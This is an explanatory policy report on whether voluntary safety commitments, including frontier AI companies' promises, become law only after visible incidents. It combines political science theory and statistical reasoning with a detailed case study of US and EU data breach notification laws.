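# Do voluntary technology safety commitments become law only after visible incidents?

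## How a voluntary promise can become law

Companies that work with hazardous technologies often adopt safety measures before any law requires them, as chemical manufacturers and airlines did in the twentieth century. Since 2023, companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made a series of safety promises. Voluntary promises like these sometimes become law after an accident or attack that the whole public can see. Contrary to a common view, safety laws have also passed without a disaster, and some disasters have led to no new law. Even when a law follows an accident, politicians may have argued over the same bill for years beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the accident caused.

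In this report, a *voluntary commitment* is a safety practice that a company or industry publicly promises or adopts without being legally required to. In 2018, for example, Google said it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that commitment in early 2025, according to the forecaster Wildeford in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

*Hardening* means turning a voluntary commitment into a legal duty with a penalty for breach. For example, airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations, and US regulators later based formal rules on those practices.

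A *visible incident* is a dated, widely reported event that involves actual harm or intrusion and that the public links to the technology. The 1911 collapse of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, for example, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A *warning without harm* is a test result, near miss or demonstrated capability that shows a danger before anyone is hurt. It could be signs of stress in a dam that still stands, or a test before release in which an AI model finds a way to break into a computer network.

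### From promise to licence

A safety practice can bind a company to very different degrees. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Nobody directly; customers, staff and the press can protest | Reputation |
| Industry code | The trade association | Standing in the association, at worst membership |
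| Pact brokered by government | The government, through publicity and the threat of a law | Embarrassment, perhaps a stricter rule later |
| Legal duty to publish and follow one's own plan | A regulator or attorney general | Fines for publishing nothing or for departing from the plan |
| Legal duty to meet a set standard | A regulator, often with power to audit | Fines and orders to fix the fault |
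| Licence before release | The licensing agency | No lawful sale without approval |

A voluntary promise becomes law when a legal duty to publish and follow a plan replaces a brokered pact. California chose this duty for its 2025 law on frontier AI. It is still fairly light because the company writes the plan, and a company that openly replaces a strict plan with a looser one may still be obeying the law. A set standard removes that freedom. In aviation, for example, software developers must document their work throughout the software's life, and aviation authorities audit the documents. The strictest rules apply to medicines, since a manufacturer needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* contrasts this with the usual American approach to AI, in which regulators tend to step in after harm has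 occurred.

The right-hand column describes the penalties the law allows, which agencies may not impose in practice. According to Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026), US federal agencies lack the authority, and sometimes the will, to impose significant penalties on companies in the information economy. A weakly enforced legal standard may change company behavior less than a voluntary promise that customers watch closely.

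Wildeford describes the usual route through these forms as gradual. Companies write internal policies, and governments then bring the companies into a pact with broad goals. Practices that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow it, or if it proves insufficient, legislators write it into law.

A brokered pact between government and industry may mean that a law is further away, not closer. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Thomas Lyon (2003) argues that US governments tend to create voluntary environmental programmes when political resistance has already made a law impossible. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, dropped them by June, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Lyon adds that companies have a reason to fight harder against a bill when they expect a gentler voluntary programme if it fails.

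### Promises that bind indirectly

A promise can have legal consequences even if no legislature acts on it. Under US negligence law, people harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care can sue it, and courts often judge what was reasonable by what comparable companies do. If most AI developers run a certain test and one skips it, the industry's practice becomes evidence against that developer.

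Courts can also require more care than is common practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Leaving the radio out was common practice at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. They are right, but that force is limited because a negligence suit needs someone who has already suffered harm. Before an accident, negligence law can influence companies only through their fear of being sued.

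Consumer protection law can apply earlier. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarizes deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A broken safety promise could fit that description. In July 2023 the White House announced commitments by leading AI companies, and four days later *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them.

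MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the FTC had told AI companies to honour their commitments to customers however and wherever they made them. That warning mainly concerned customer data. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Neither text covers tests for catastrophic risks. A company can also publicly withdraw a promise, as Google did, which makes it hard to accuse the company of misleading anyone from then on.

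Governments can also bind companies by writing a safety practice into purchase contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms risks losing the contract. Sanchez-Graells, in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, calls this "AI regulation by contract" and is sceptical that public buyers can do it effectively. Contract terms also don't bind companies that don't want the government's business.

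### Why law might wait for an accident

The main reason to expect safety rules to come late is that they cost a few well-organised companies a lot of money, while the benefit is spread over millions of people, none of whom gains enough to spend much time campaigning. The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem of collective action in 1965. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) traces a version of it to the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who observed in 1955 that most regulatory laws come from brief moments of intense political agitation. Between those moments, public attention goes elsewhere, the companies regain their influence, and policy can stay unchanged for a long time. In what political scientists call a "policy monopoly", stable conditions control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it (Brookings, *From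 agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

An accident upsets this arrangement because it makes a scattered public pay attention at the same time. Melnick describes "inattentive publics", voters who hold an opinion but rarely follow the details. Legislators fear them because a skilled campaigner can turn a vague opinion into anger at a particular vote, which is much easier after a disaster.

The political scientist John Kingdon put these ideas into a widely used model in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as three separate streams. The first is problems competing for officials' attention, the second is proposed solutions, and the third is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials take the public mood to be. A "policy window" opens when advocates can join all three. Problems often need a push to get noticed,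 and Kingdon called one kind of push a *focusing event*.

Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. It must also be harmful "or revealing the possibility of future harms", which makes focusing events a broader category than visible incidents. A near miss that everyone hears about at once could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but a worrying test result in a technical report probably would not, because specialists would know of it long before the public did.

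Slow-moving dangers reach the agenda differently from sudden events. For infectious diseases, officials usually react to indicators such as case counts, which build up over weeks or months. But DeLeo and colleagues find no sharp distinction between the two routes. Indicators that rise fast enough can force an issue onto the agenda much as a sudden event does. A rapid series of warnings without harm might therefore have some of the effect of an accident, although the researchers' examples, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, had already sickened and killed thousands of people.

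An accident alone is not enough to produce a law. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, writes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves. Someone has to have a solution ready during the short period when change is possible. Because that period is short, opponents try to slow the process down until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, according to Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, whereas the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because the politics of nuclear power were already so polarised. US school shootings also seldom change the law, despite the enormous attention they get.

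This theory predicts a long period in which nothing passes, followed by either a law soon after an incident or no law at all. Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it. The theory also implies that the law's main ideas will be older than the incident.

### Why law might come first

The claim that crises produce regulation is so widely accepted that hardly any scholars examine it. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) repeat this earlier criticism in *Recalibrating risk*, and they cite the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a case of regulation without a preceding crisis. Several theories explain how a law can pass without a crisis, and in most of them some companies want the law.

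When states start to pass different rules, a company that sells nationwide may prefer a single federal law, especially one with *preemption*, the power to override state laws on the same subject. DeShazo, in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, calls this "defensive preemption". In an older example, the first significant federal air pollution legislation came about partly because the car and soft coal industries wanted to escape inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. If the theory is right, federal law will follow the spread of state laws, with or without an accident. Its predictions have a mixed record. DeShazo expected US climate legislation with a cap-and-trade system, a market in emission permits, to arrive soon, but Congress has never enacted one for greenhouse gases. The theory also explains little about why the first states acted. If they were reacting to an accident,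 that accident still led indirectly to the federal law.

A company may also want a law because the law would hurt its competitors more than itself. DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and profit margins were low. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 percent cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. By June 1990 governments had amended the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so in Lyon's account it gained more than anyone from a rule that forced the whole market to switch to them.

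Melnick warns against reading too much into such stories. American CFC producers were slow to support the treaty, and Congress later taxed away their windfall. Companies in such coalitions are usually junior partners to people who want the rule for its own sake, and they could rarely win alone. If that is right, a market leader's support can help a law pass sooner but is unlikely to start the process.

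DuPont's pledge also gave officials evidence that other companies could presumably give up CFCs at a bearable cost, and a costly pledge was more believable than anything a lobbyist might say. Wildeford similarly argues that a voluntary trial of an AI rule shows legislators that the rule is workable and will not backfire. If this is right, we would expect laws to closely resemble what the leading companies already do and to pass once the practice has a track record, but we could not predict when. Wildeford doubts that this is fast enough, since aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI capabilities change within two or three years.

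### Promises made to keep the law away

Companies may instead regulate themselves to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Their argument depends on political campaigns being expensive for the public. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and organising to get it would cost them 4. Without voluntary action, they will campaign. If the industry offers measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so they won't. The industry avoids the law by giving up most of what it would have demanded.

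It follows that companies should promise more when the threat of law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat. They found that companies cut releases more where the threat had grown.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme fits the model. The industry's trade association created this safety and environmental code after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and after a survey showed that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco companies. All members had to sign up to the code, and one of its main purposes was to prevent government intervention. In this case a visible incident helped produce the voluntary commitment, so the sequence does not always run from a promise to an accident to a law.

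Experiments suggest that the tactic can weaken demand for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) showed voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The experiments measured preferences rather than how a legislature acts after a disaster, but the result supports the model's central step. A separate theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) leads to the compatible conclusion that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

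If these authors are right, we should expect laws to come late and industries to make their most generous promises when a law looks most likely. An accident can end the delay by showing that the promises were not enough. Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when every company in the industry had joined, which suggests that a single large company could also end the delay, before anyone has been hurt, if it revives demand for a law by refusing to sign or by dropping its commitments.

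## Stating the claim so that evidence can refute it

Scholars who trace safety laws to crises use the word "crisis" for different things. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) lists sudden disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak; birth defects from the sedative thalidomide, which came to light slowly; and *The Jungle*, a novel about meatpacking that helped pass the US food and drug law of 1906. With a definition this broad, almost every law has a crisis behind it, and no evidence could count against the claim that safety laws come only after crises.

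### Necessity, acceleration and timing

People who say that safety promises become law "only after a disaster" may mean any of three things.

The *necessity claim* is that voluntary safety commitments become law only after a visible incident. A commitment that became law without such an incident beforehand would refute it. One case is enough in principle, but a few well-documented ones are safer, because a single case may rest on a wrong date or an overlooked accident.

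The *acceleration claim* is that commitments become law sooner, or more often, after an incident. It allows for some commitments to become law without an incident, so one such case can't refute it. It would be refuted by evidence that commitments become law at about the same rate in the years after an incident as in other years.

The *timing claim* is that when a law passes depends on the incident, while its content comes from earlier proposals. The claim is false if the main duties in these laws do not appear in any document from before the incident, or if the laws' dates are unrelated to incidents. The US drug law of 1938 fits the claim so far. Senate hearings on drug bills began in December 1933, almost four years before a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people.

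A dispute about revolutions shows that evidence can refute a claim of necessity without refuting a claim of acceleration. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign military threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, checked the idea against Latin American history. She counted eight serious military defeats, only one of which led to a revolution within 20 years, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. Defeat was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, used the same cases to compare rates. Even on a deliberately cautious count, a revolution followed one in eight defeats, compared with about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat. This supports the acceleration claim, but only weakly, because it depends on a single country,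 Bolivia.

Sekhon adds that a difference in rates doesn't prove a cause. Weak states may attract both invasions and revolutions. Likewise, a fast-growing industry may have more accidents and attract more attention from legislators, who might have passed the same law without the accidents.

### What counts as an incident

Damage to a company's own equipment doesn't make an event a visible incident, because companies have always had private reasons to avoid it. An event counts as widely reported only if national general news outlets cover it prominently within a month, and articles in the trade press are not enough. DeLeo and colleagues measured attention to epidemics by counting mentions in both the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. Only news coverage should count here, though, because speeches in Congress are already part of the political response.

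The threshold for how big an accident must be to count must be high and fixed in advance. Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020), in *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, study a similar problem in physics: whether a disturbance in one sensor is related to a signal in another. A rare, loud disturbance can be stronger evidence of a connection than a common, quiet one that is closer in time. Their method tries several loudness thresholds and keeps the most striking match. This makes coincidences look more impressive than they are, so the physicists check how often randomly chosen moments give an equally striking result. A historian who sets the accident threshold after looking at the laws also exaggerates coincidences, and usually doesn't check for it.

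The incident must also involve the technology that the rule covers, and the failure must be one that the rule could have prevented or made less harmful. An incident abroad counts if it was big news at home.

Finally, the law should pass within two years of the incident, the period in which Birkland looked for effects. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, also kept the period short. A short period helps because members of Congress who voted for toxic waste cleanup years after a scandal may by then have cared more about the money the cleanup brought to their districts. But it can also leave out earlier incidents that contributed to the law. According to research that DeLeo and colleagues review, policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up rather than after a single event. Each case therefore lists earlier incidents as well as the last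 one before the law.

### How to show a causal link

An incident can meet all these conditions without having influenced the law. Political scientists test for such influence by *process tracing*, which means searching the history of one case for evidence that favours one explanation over its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test.

A "straw in the wind" is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more plausible. A preamble that names the accident is evidence of this kind, because legislators tend to cite a tragedy in support of a bill they already wanted. A "hoop test" can rule an explanation out but can't confirm it. For an incident to explain a safety law, it must have come before the decisive vote, and the bill must not already have been on course to pass.

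A "smoking gun" is strong evidence for an explanation, but not finding one doesn't disprove the explanation. One example would be a committee report stating that an accident had revived a stalled bill. Another would be a legislator who opposed a text before the accident, supported it afterwards and gave the accident as the reason. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. In social science, a single piece of evidence rarely does both, but several pieces together sometimes can.

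Kahn compared how members of the US House of Representatives voted on bills tied to five famous environmental disasters with how they voted on other environmental bills. On average they were less likely to support the disaster bills, though liberal members from the Northeast were often more likely to. Environmentalists may propose tougher bills after a disaster and lose some moderate votes, so the lower support doesn't necessarily mean that disasters turned Congress against regulation. Votes show that a member changed their mind only if the bills have the same or nearly the same text.

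The evidence needed to call a law reactive depends on how close the incident is to the law in subject and time. If the incident involved the same technology and kind of failure that the law addresses, and the law passed within two years, a passed hoop test and several pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence are enough. If the incident happened in another industry or much longer ago, the case needs smoking-gun evidence.

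### Ready proposals and the case record

A proposal counts as ready only if it predates the incident and contains the law's main duty. A speech calling for action doesn't qualify. Brookings describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly worked out, technically viable and easy to implement. A bill or draft rule usually comes closest to that description.

An accident can matter even if a proposal was ready before it happened. It probably mattered if the bill had been stuck for eight years and passed four months after the accident, but probably didn't if the bill was already a week from its final vote. The proposal may itself be a response to an older accident, in which case the record has to include that one too.

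Each case ends with the same six entries.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Commitment | The promise or practice, who adopted it, and when |
| Ready proposal | The oldest bill, draft rule or official recommendation with the law's main duty, or "none" |
| Incident | The date, the harm and how closely it matches the rule; or a warning without harm; or "none" |
| Law | The date of passage, the duty and the penalty, or "none" |
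| Entry into force | The date from which companies had to comply |
| Verdict | Reactive, anticipatory, unclear or still voluntary, with the evidence that decided it |

"Unclear" is for laws that followed an incident without good evidence of a link between the two. The "law" entry must describe a duty on companies because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, many policies adopted after disasters only put more money into existing programmes. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, the House voted 350 to 10 for an extra $5 million to train inspectors, which did not turn any voluntary commitment into law.

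### Two hard cases

In 1986, Congress made factories in many industries report their toxic emissions every year and take part in planning for chemical emergencies. Kahn quotes a legal scholar, Richard Lazarus, who traces the renewed interest in legislation to Bhopal. The accident clearly matches the law as it applies to chemical plants. Paper mills are a different industry, but the emergency planning still fits because they can leak chlorine. The annual reports fit less well because they mostly concern routine pollution, which had nothing to do with the Bhopal leak. Calling that part of the law reactive would require direct evidence, such as a committee report crediting Bhopal with its passage. By the same rule, an AI law that merely mentioned Chernobyl in its preamble would count as anticipatory if no AI incident had come before it.

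Three Mile Island is harder to classify. In March 1979 one of the plant's reactors partly melted down, but very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died or was injured. The public still reacted as if to a disaster. Polls that Kahn cites show support for building more nuclear plants falling from 57 percent in the month before the accident to 46 percent a month after it. The House rejected a moratorium on new construction permits, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to notify it of problems immediately.

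Under the rules above, Three Mile Island is a warning without harm, so a safety rule that followed it counts against the necessity claim. A defender of the claim could reasonably call this a technicality, because the accident was as public as any disaster and easily fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The verdict should therefore mention both the lack of harm and the publicity. A weaker necessity claim, that commitments become law only after a shock the whole public notices, is consistent with this case but would be refuted by a law prompted by test results that only specialists had read.

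### How luck produces a pattern

Checking whether an accident came before each safety law is a weak test of the necessity claim, because nearly every law will have an earlier accident even if accidents have no effect on lawmaking.

Suppose that qualifying incidents occur at random, at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and that legislators ignore them. A two-year period then contains one incident on average. The chance that it contains none is *e* to the power of minus that average, or *e*⁻¹, which is about 37 percent. About 63 percent of laws would therefore have an incident in the two years before them by chance alone.

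| Average frequency of qualifying incidents | Laws with an incident in the previous two years, by luck |
|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 10% |
| One every 4 years | 39% |
| One every 2 years | 63% |
| One a year | 86% |

The size threshold matters because a match within two years is evidence for the claim if only once-in-20-years disasters count, but almost no evidence if every widely reported data breach counts. Counting incidents both before and after a date, such as the day a legislator introduced the bill, doubles the period and raises the chance of a coincidental match from 63 percent to 86 percent.

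*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) develops a version of this calculation to test whether floods trigger epidemics. That version starts with a known number of events. If ten incidents fall at random within 20 years, each has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the two years before a given law. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so 65 percent of laws would follow an incident within two years by chance.

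With ten laws and a 63 percent chance of a match for each, luck produces eight or more matches about 22 percent of the time, so finding that eight out of ten safety laws followed an accident would be weak evidence. This calculation assumes that the laws' two-year periods don't overlap and that incidents don't cluster. Real accidents often cluster, which leaves longer quiet periods and makes lucky matches somewhat rarer.

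Donges and colleagues also distinguish the share of epidemics that followed a flood from the share of floods that led to an epidemic. For safety laws, the necessity claim concerns the share of laws that followed an incident. That share could be 100 percent even if nineteen out of twenty incidents led to no law.

### Following promises forward

Collecting only laws that passed means choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes uses a theory about economic growth to show how this can mislead researchers. Researchers had noticed that five fast-growing economies, including Taiwan and South Korea, all kept trade unions weak, and concluded that this helped growth. When Geddes rated labour repression in a much larger group of developing countries, she found it was just as common in the slow-growing ones.

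Studies that start from famous disasters have the opposite gap. People remember some disasters partly because of the laws that followed, and they forget many that changed nothing. All five of Kahn's disasters led to votes in Congress, so we can't use his study to estimate how often a disaster leads to a vote. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing 85 countries, whether or not they had reformed. Countries with more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards generally did not improve their disaster policies more than the rest. This is evidence against a simple acceleration claim, but only modest evidence about technology law, because the governments graded their own progress and there is no company to blame for a storm.

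Research on AI regulation has a related weakness. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, observed that researchers had mostly chosen their historical comparisons by intuition. They instead scored US federal agencies on measures such as the number of restrictions they impose and their fines against large companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency ranked highest. The ranking is useful for designing an AI regulator, but it can't show whether voluntary commitments need an incident to become law, because an industry that had escaped regulation would never appear in it.

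A test of the claim should start from voluntary commitments and follow each one forward, whether or not it became law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of commitments has a combined history of 200 years, 40 of which fall within two years after an incident. Six commitments become law in those 40 years and four in the other 160, so the yearly rate is 15 percent after an incident and 2.5 percent otherwise. The four laws without a recent incident refute the claim that an incident is necessary, while the sixfold difference in rates supports the claim that incidents speed up legislation. A researcher who started from the ten laws would see that six followed an incident but could not calculate either rate.

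Even this method depends on finding the commitments. Geddes warns that a complete sample can mislead if the failures have already disappeared from it. Promises that companies quietly dropped leave few records and are unlikely to have become law, so any list of known commitments probably overstates the share that became law.

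## Data breach notification

A data breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data without permission. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress has never passed a general federal law, although many later breaches were far larger than the one that preceded California's law.

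### The break-in at the Teale data centre

On 5 April 2002, someone broke into a computer at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which stored data for the state of California. The computer held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees. Staff found the break-in on 7 May, during routine maintenance. *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner, 2003) reports that the computer was outside the centre's firewall and lacked a security patch that staff had installed on a similar server.

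State officials announced the breach on 24 May, according to UC Davis' *UC not impacted by recent hacking of controller files*, but an Assembly committee document cited in Winn's *"Better" Security Breach Notification Laws* (2009) says employees heard on 21 May. On either date, the state had waited at least two weeks to disclose it. The potential victims included Governor Gray Davis (Los Angeles Times, *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*) and state legislators (2003 bulletin by the law firm Littler). "There's a lot of people screaming," a representative of the state's engineers said in the Associated Press' *Hearing Set on Cracked California State Computer System* (2002).

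Steve Peace, a state senator who led a committee on privacy, called a hearing. He then reworked a bill he had already introduced, SB 1386, to deal with the problem, according to Skinner. The bill history in Plural Policy's *SB 1386* shows that the Senate had passed an earlier text by 32 votes to 0 on 11 April, almost four weeks before anyone discovered the break-in, and that Peace next amended it on 6 June. On 14 June the Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, wrote to him expressing "strong opposition" to the duty to disclose breaches. Peace had therefore probably added that duty on 6 June, thirteen days after the public announcement.

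The bill met some resistance in committee, including a 16 to 7 vote in August, but the Assembly passed it 78 to 0 on 26 August. The Senate accepted the changes 39 to 0 four days later. Davis signed it on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

The idea of notification probably predated the scandal. Joe Simitian, who chaired an Assembly committee on privacy, sponsored a twin bill, AB 700, which became law the same month. Simitian's office (2002) presented AB 700 as a companion to his bill on website privacy policies. In *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* (Carson, 2012), the law professor Deirdre Mulligan recalls that Simitian held hearings and asked for her advice before proposing a notification law. Carson doesn't date those hearings, so this is weaker evidence of a ready proposal than a bill printed before the break-in would be.

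Winn compares breach notification to an older model, "community right to know" laws, which make companies disclose pollution. One example is the 1986 law on toxic emissions that followed the Bhopal gas leak.

### What the law required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) required state agencies and anyone doing business in California to notify residents if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal data, or if there was reason to believe so. Personal data meant a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number and its password. Companies had lobbied to be required to notify residents only when they had proof that someone had taken the data, but legislators kept the broader wording.

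The law required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but set no fixed number of days. Customers harmed by a violation could sue for damages, and courts could order a business to comply. However, Winn points out that the law gave no public agency the money or the task of checking who complied. A company that expected nobody to find out about a breach had little legal reason to report it.

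The law also let organisations delay notice if the police decided it would hamper an investigation. A police task force had told the Teale centre not to report its breach for this reason, so part of the delay that angered state employees might have been legal under the new law.

### Did the break-in cause the law?

The law closely matches the incident, since both concern unauthorised access to computerised personal data and late notice to the victims. The governor signed it four months after the breach became public. Peace rewrote the bill after the unanimous vote in April, so that vote doesn't show that a notification law was already on its way. The rewrite is the best evidence that the breach led to the law, and it is close to conclusive.

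The law's preamble cites the growth of identity theft, including a 108 percent rise in cases received by the Los Angeles County Sheriff in 2000, but does not mention the Teale centre. This suggests that Peace could have argued for the law without the break-in, but not that he would have done so that year or won every vote on the floor.

The timing alone would prove little, because large breaches were common. Within the next twelve months, according to Skinner, thieves took the records of 55,000 people at the University of Texas and eight million credit card numbers from a data processor in Nebraska. The Teale breach was unusual mainly because legislators were among those affected and received the same warning letter as the people they represent. This may have mattered more than the number of records.

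### ChoicePoint and the other states

For more than two years after California passed its breach notification law, no other state passed one. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal data on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. California's law required the company to notify affected Californians. ChoicePoint notified people in other states only after heavy publicity, according to Regan's *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (2009).

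Legislators outside California could now see that their own residents had no right to the warning Californians received, and they could copy the text of California's law.

| Date | States with a notification law | Latest additions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | 1 | California |
| End of 2005 | More than 20 | Including New York and Texas |
| June 2009 | 44 | |
| End of 2010 | 46 | Missouri, Mississippi |
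| April 2014 | 47 | Kentucky |
| April 2017 | 48 | New Mexico |
| March 2018 | 50 | South Dakota, Alabama |

No other state passed a breach notification law in the 29 months between California enacting its law and the ChoicePoint disclosure, and 43 states did so in the 52 months after the disclosure. This strongly supports the claim that the incident accelerated legislation, but other states might also have been waiting to see how California's law worked, since it had been in force for only 19 months when ChoicePoint made its disclosure. Because the scandal gave the law good publicity as well as embarrassing data brokers, it is hard to separate the effect of the incident from the effect of a successful example.

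The 49 state laws that followed California's should count as one case, because most states adapted California's text and all of them reacted to the same national news.

### How disclosure creates more incidents

Before 2003 most breaches stayed secret. A 2005 FBI study found that only 20 percent of firms would report a serious breach to the police if no law required it, according to a *Wired* article that the security specialist Adam Shostack (2009) quoted on a mailing list. If, hypothetically, 100 serious breaches happened every year and a new law raised the number that companies disclosed from 20 to 60, the public would hear of three times as many breaches even though data was no less safe.

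In 2005, LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank disclosed breaches soon after ChoicePoint did. By the end of October, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, had counted 80 breaches in eight months, affecting more than 50 million people. Each disclosure gave legislators in states without a notification law another reason to pass one, and those laws then made more breaches public. Incident reporting for critical infrastructure or AI could start the same process.

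This feedback makes the necessity claim almost impossible to test on later breach laws. With ten known breaches a month, any law passed after 2005 has an incident shortly before it, whatever its cause. Kentucky passed its law four months after the retailer Target disclosed a huge theft of card data, and South Dakota and Alabama passed theirs about six months after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed an even larger breach. Because so many other breaches were in the news, this timing is weak evidence that those two prompted the laws.

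The feedback can also weaken. Experts in the *Wired* article said consumers had begun to throw breach letters away as junk mail. Some states also narrowed the duty to notify. Connecticut, for instance, exempted companies that reasonably concluded, after investigating and consulting the authorities, that a breach was unlikely to harm anyone. Winn adds that nobody knows how many companies fail to disclose breaches, so the number reported is a poor measure of the number that happen.

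### Why Congress did not follow

Members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills on breach notification in the two years after ChoicePoint's disclosure. Committees in both chambers approved several, but none became a general law. Larger breaches did not lead to one either. In 2007 the public learned that hackers had stolen card data from T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, both owned by TJX. The 2013 Target theft involved about 40 million payment cards. The 2017 Equifax breach affected nearly half of the US population, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which also cites news reports that it was only the fifth largest breach at the time.

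Regan gives two main reasons for the early failures. First, eight congressional committees had authority over part of the subject. In 2006 two House committees each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own, which made passage by the full House less likely. Second, software companies and banks wanted one federal law to preempt the various state laws, but supporters of the stricter state laws feared that Congress would replace them with something weaker. Simitian supported a national law but warned Congress not to sacrifice California's standard "on the altar of federal regulation", according to Route Fifty's *Don't undo progress, California legislator asks* (2007).

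The theory of defensive preemption predicts that companies facing many different state laws will obtain a federal one. Companies asked for a federal breach notification law as early as May 2005, but two decades later they still don't have it, which counts against the theory. The spread of state laws gave companies a reason to want a federal law, but it gave consumer advocates a reason to resist one. It also left the public with less to gain from one. Lawyers were already advising companies in 2003 to notify everyone affected by a breach, not only Californians, so people in states without a law often received letters anyway.

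Congress did react to one breach, in 2006, when the Department of Veterans Affairs lost control of personal data on 26.5 million veterans. It passed a law that year requiring the department to set rules for notifying them. The law applied to a single agency and did not override any state's rules for companies, so the usual dispute over preemption did not arise. It placed no new duty on industry in general, so it doesn't count as hardening.

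Regan describes US privacy law in general as driven by incidents. One of her examples is the 1988 law on video rental records, which Congress passed after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. But her examples are all laws that passed. The breaches at TJX, Target and Equifax show that a bill can fail even after an enormous incident because of a dispute about who should make the rules.

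### Rules without a single trigger

Three important notification rules have no obvious incident behind them. The first covers US health data. Congress included it in the economic stimulus law of 17 February 2009, alongside measures to promote electronic health records. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects more than 500 people, they must also tell the federal health department and usually the media. The rule left stricter state laws in force, which avoided the dispute that had blocked a general federal notification law. It was also part of a much larger bill that Congress wanted to pass quickly.

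The European Union's rule is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a broad privacy law. Under Article 33, an organisation must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The fine for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Its main purpose was to replace a 1995 directive that member states had implemented in different ways.

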